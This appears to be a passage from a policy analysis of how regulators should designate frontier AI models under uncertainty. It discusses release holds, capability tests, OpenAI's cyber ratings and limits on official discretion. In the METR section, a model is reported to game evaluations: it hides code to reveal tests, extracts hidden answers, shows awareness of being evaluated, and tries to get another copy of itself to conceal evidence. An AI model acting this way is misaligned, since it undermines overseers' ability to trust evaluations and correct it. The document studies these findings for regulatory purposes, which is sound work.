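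The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, while the prospect of better evidence is a reason to postpone a costly decision. A short hold on release can serve both aims. Suppose Heron's developer plans to publish the weights, the chance of disaster is 0.05%, and a six-week hold would cost $5 million. Full designation would save an expected $25 million but cost $50 million, so it is not worthwhile. If a reliable safety test will be available by the end of the hold, the official needs to designate Heron only if the result shows that it is dangerous. The hold then has an expected net benefit of about $20 million, and it is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is above about 0.01%.

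This result depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test catches only half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the average gain falls to about $2.5 million. If it wrongly flags 20%, the hold costs more than it saves.

### What capability tests can establish

A 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit research group, shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures an AI agent's "50% time horizon", which is the time a human would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

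GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
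|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law required a license for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need one under two of the three methods. An official could defend using any of the three methods. A model that cheats has not done the assigned task, but its ability to break out of a test's constraints may be what worries a regulator.

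METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This expert judgment is reasonable, but a company disputing a designation could fairly object that it did not come from the independent test.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, observed that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. METR did not report that the model had concealed an ability. But a model that can identify a test could behave better in it than it would with customers, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it appears.

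METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported openly bad behavior, including an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that without deep access to the developer's internal systems, an evaluator that sees a model only shortly before release cannot tell whether the model behaves better or has learned to avoid detection.

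### From test scores to people in a laboratory

High scores on biology benchmarks do not show how much a model would help someone with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

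The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect, so it does not prove that AI gives no help. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

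Even this unusually good evidence does not show whether the added risk meets the cost rule. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a novice attack causing $100 billion of harm, and that AI multiplies that chance by the same factor as it multiplied success in the trial. At the central estimate of 1.4, AI adds about 0.04 percentage points to the risk, which is below the break-even probability of 0.1%. At the upper estimate of 2.62, it adds about 0.16 points, which is above the break-even probability. The trial also provides no evidence for the starting figure of 1 in 1,000.

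Its results may not apply to current models either. The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, so an official who ordered a similar trial for a new model would wait about eight months for the answer. The participants' problems also suggest where better models might help more. Participants struggled most to choose DNA fragments and reagents, because the models often got these wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

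### How OpenAI handles doubt about its own models

Developers face the same problem under their own safety policies, and when in doubt, OpenAI has tended to assume the higher level of danger. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber risk, "High" and "Critical". Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* quotes the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. According to SiliconANGLE, GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models received the High rating.

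OpenAI took the same approach one level up with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the preliminary evidence on Astra as one reason to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

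On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's definition, this means that the model, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with what *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

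A regulator could learn from OpenAI, which announced its doubt within hours, began to treat the model more cautiously, and took 25 days to reach a firmer conclusion. Its rating is fairly credible because a Critical designation created extra work for the company, although it may also have served as advertising.

"Cannot rule out" would be a poor legal test without further definition. Almost nobody can rule out an unknown ability in a new model, so an official could use the phrase to designate almost any new model. A statute would need to specify which tests a developer must pass to remove the doubt. A developer can also decide how to act on its own rating. OpenAI concluded that safeguards made it acceptable to release a Critical model, but a licensing authority might have refused on the same evidence.

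### Whether an official should have the last word

The first argument for giving an official the last word is that the official can designate systems the legislature did not foresee. A statutory list may omit Heron's skill, and its developer may have stopped training just below a compute threshold. Discretion, like standards in general, lets the law cover such systems without an amendment. An official can also act quickly, whereas few legislatures could change a definition in the 25 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its confirmation. Finally, the official may have intelligence about attackers that no developer can obtain.

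Discretion is also easiest to abuse when the evidence is weak. If credible estimates of the risk differ a thousandfold, an official can find support for designating almost any model or for leaving it alone. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier scholarship that criticizes the EU AI Act's vague criteria because they could lead to uneven and politically influenced designations. Even a minister acting in good faith may find the more optimistic expert more convincing if he or she wants a domestic company to succeed.

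Even with discretion, the government still depends on developers for most of its evidence. Koessler and colleagues note that a developer has an incentive to produce low risk estimates when high ones would restrict it. An open-ended standard may make this worse, because it gives a company with a large legal and technical staff more to argue about.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey 2025) argues that the AI Act has built this uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. Carey criticizes the Act because its standard of capability changes over time and its criteria for designation are unweighted. The Act also leaves much of the work of identifying systemic risks to providers, and he expects them to concentrate on risks that engineers can measure. He notes that the third draft of the Code of Practice listed risks to fundamental rights as ones providers could consider, separate from the risks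 that every provider had to assess.

The 10²⁵ threshold gives developers considerable certainty about the law because they can calculate whether they have crossed it, so Carey goes too far when he writes that it provides none. The threshold does not show whether a model is dangerous, however. His criticism is stronger against the capability test and the unweighted criteria, where a developer may be unsure both how the law applies and whether its model is dangerous.

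Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, considers whether the EU's legislature may delegate such choices at all. Under the Meroni doctrine, named after an early judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the legislature may delegate the power to carry out a policy but not wide discretion to balance conflicting interests. A court must be able to review the delegated decisions against objective criteria. Palumbo argues that the AI Act exceeds this limit by letting companies and the Commission decide what is needed to protect values such as public health and "society as a whole". He acknowledges that the court has never applied the doctrine to this kind of risk regulation.

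His article mainly concerns how companies manage systemic risk after classification, but the distinction also helps with designation. Estimating the probability that Heron will enable a major attack is a technical question, even if the answer is uncertain. Deciding how many harmless models to burden in order to catch one dangerous model is a political question. Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators than companies make the political choice. Palumbo's reasoning implies that the legislature should make it, for example by specifying in the statute how strong a suspicion must be before an official may act. The official would then make the final decision only on whether the evidence meets that standard.

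### Ways to limit the discretion

A legislature can start by narrowing the range of cases in which officials have discretion. British nuclear regulation uses two limits for the yearly risk that a plant will kill a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. An AI statute could use two capability levels similarly. Officials would have to designate models above the upper level, could not designate those below the lower one, and would use their judgment only in between. This would not help with a danger that capability tests do not cover, so the statute would need a narrow exception for new evidence.

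For the cases in between, the official's written reasons should include the range of probabilities considered, the expected harm, the share of that harm designation would prevent, and the cost of designation. They should also identify the evidence that would change the decision. A developer could then see whether its model needed a license because of a test result or because the official was pessimistic about attackers. The figures would be rough, and an official might choose them to fit a conclusion already reached. Publishing reasons for every case makes that harder, because a company can compare the decision about its model with the decision about a competitor's. Companies can make that comparison only if the criteria are public, and the NSA's are not.

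The argument for a short hold supports provisional designation with an expiry date. The official could act on a reasonable suspicion, and the designation would lapse unless new evidence supported it. The expiry period should pause while a developer withholds access to the model, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying. Renewal should require evidence that did not exist the first time, as the FRONTIER Act provides for its emergency orders. Otherwise, repeated extensions can make a temporary measure permanent.

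How long a hold should last depends on the type of risk. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to firm up its assessment of Astra's hacking ability, so a limit of 45 days is realistic for cyber risk. A laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues takes about eight months, far longer than the first two stages of an order under the FRONTIER Act combined. For biological risks, a legislature must either accept weaker evidence, such as written tests, or allow a much longer hold. Allowing the longer hold for every type of risk would be the worst solution, because most developers would be waiting for a trial that nobody was running.

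Outside experts can reduce the government's dependence on the developer if they are independent of it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. The review did not change METR's conclusions, and METR considers the arrangement a step forward. But it notes that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could give assessors the right to access the model and the right to report their conclusions to the regulator without the company's approval.

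The regulator can also divide a risk into steps and have a different expert assess each one, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much a model helps someone obtain materials and another how much it helps with release. This makes it harder for any one expert to steer the overall estimate towards a preferred answer. Someone still has to combine the estimates, however, and errors can multiply across the steps.

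A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but the law must also specify what happens if the official misses it. Under De Mooy's proposal for the US review, the developer could then release its model. This works reasonably well for a hosted service, which the developer can withdraw if later evidence is bad. If the developer intends to publish the weights, it would be safer to extend the hold once, for a fixed period, and require the head of the agency to explain the delay to the legislature. Otherwise an understaffed agency could allow an irreversible release by falling behind.

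An appeal would let a judge check the official's reasoning, as in the MetLife case. The judge could tell whether the official had ignored one of the two estimates, even without knowing whether the true probability is 1% or 0.001%. An appeal would be useful during a 45-day hold only if it were heard within days, perhaps by a specialist panel whose members can read a test report. The panel could also hear complaints from the independent experts when an official declines to designate a model, since the developer would not appeal that decision.
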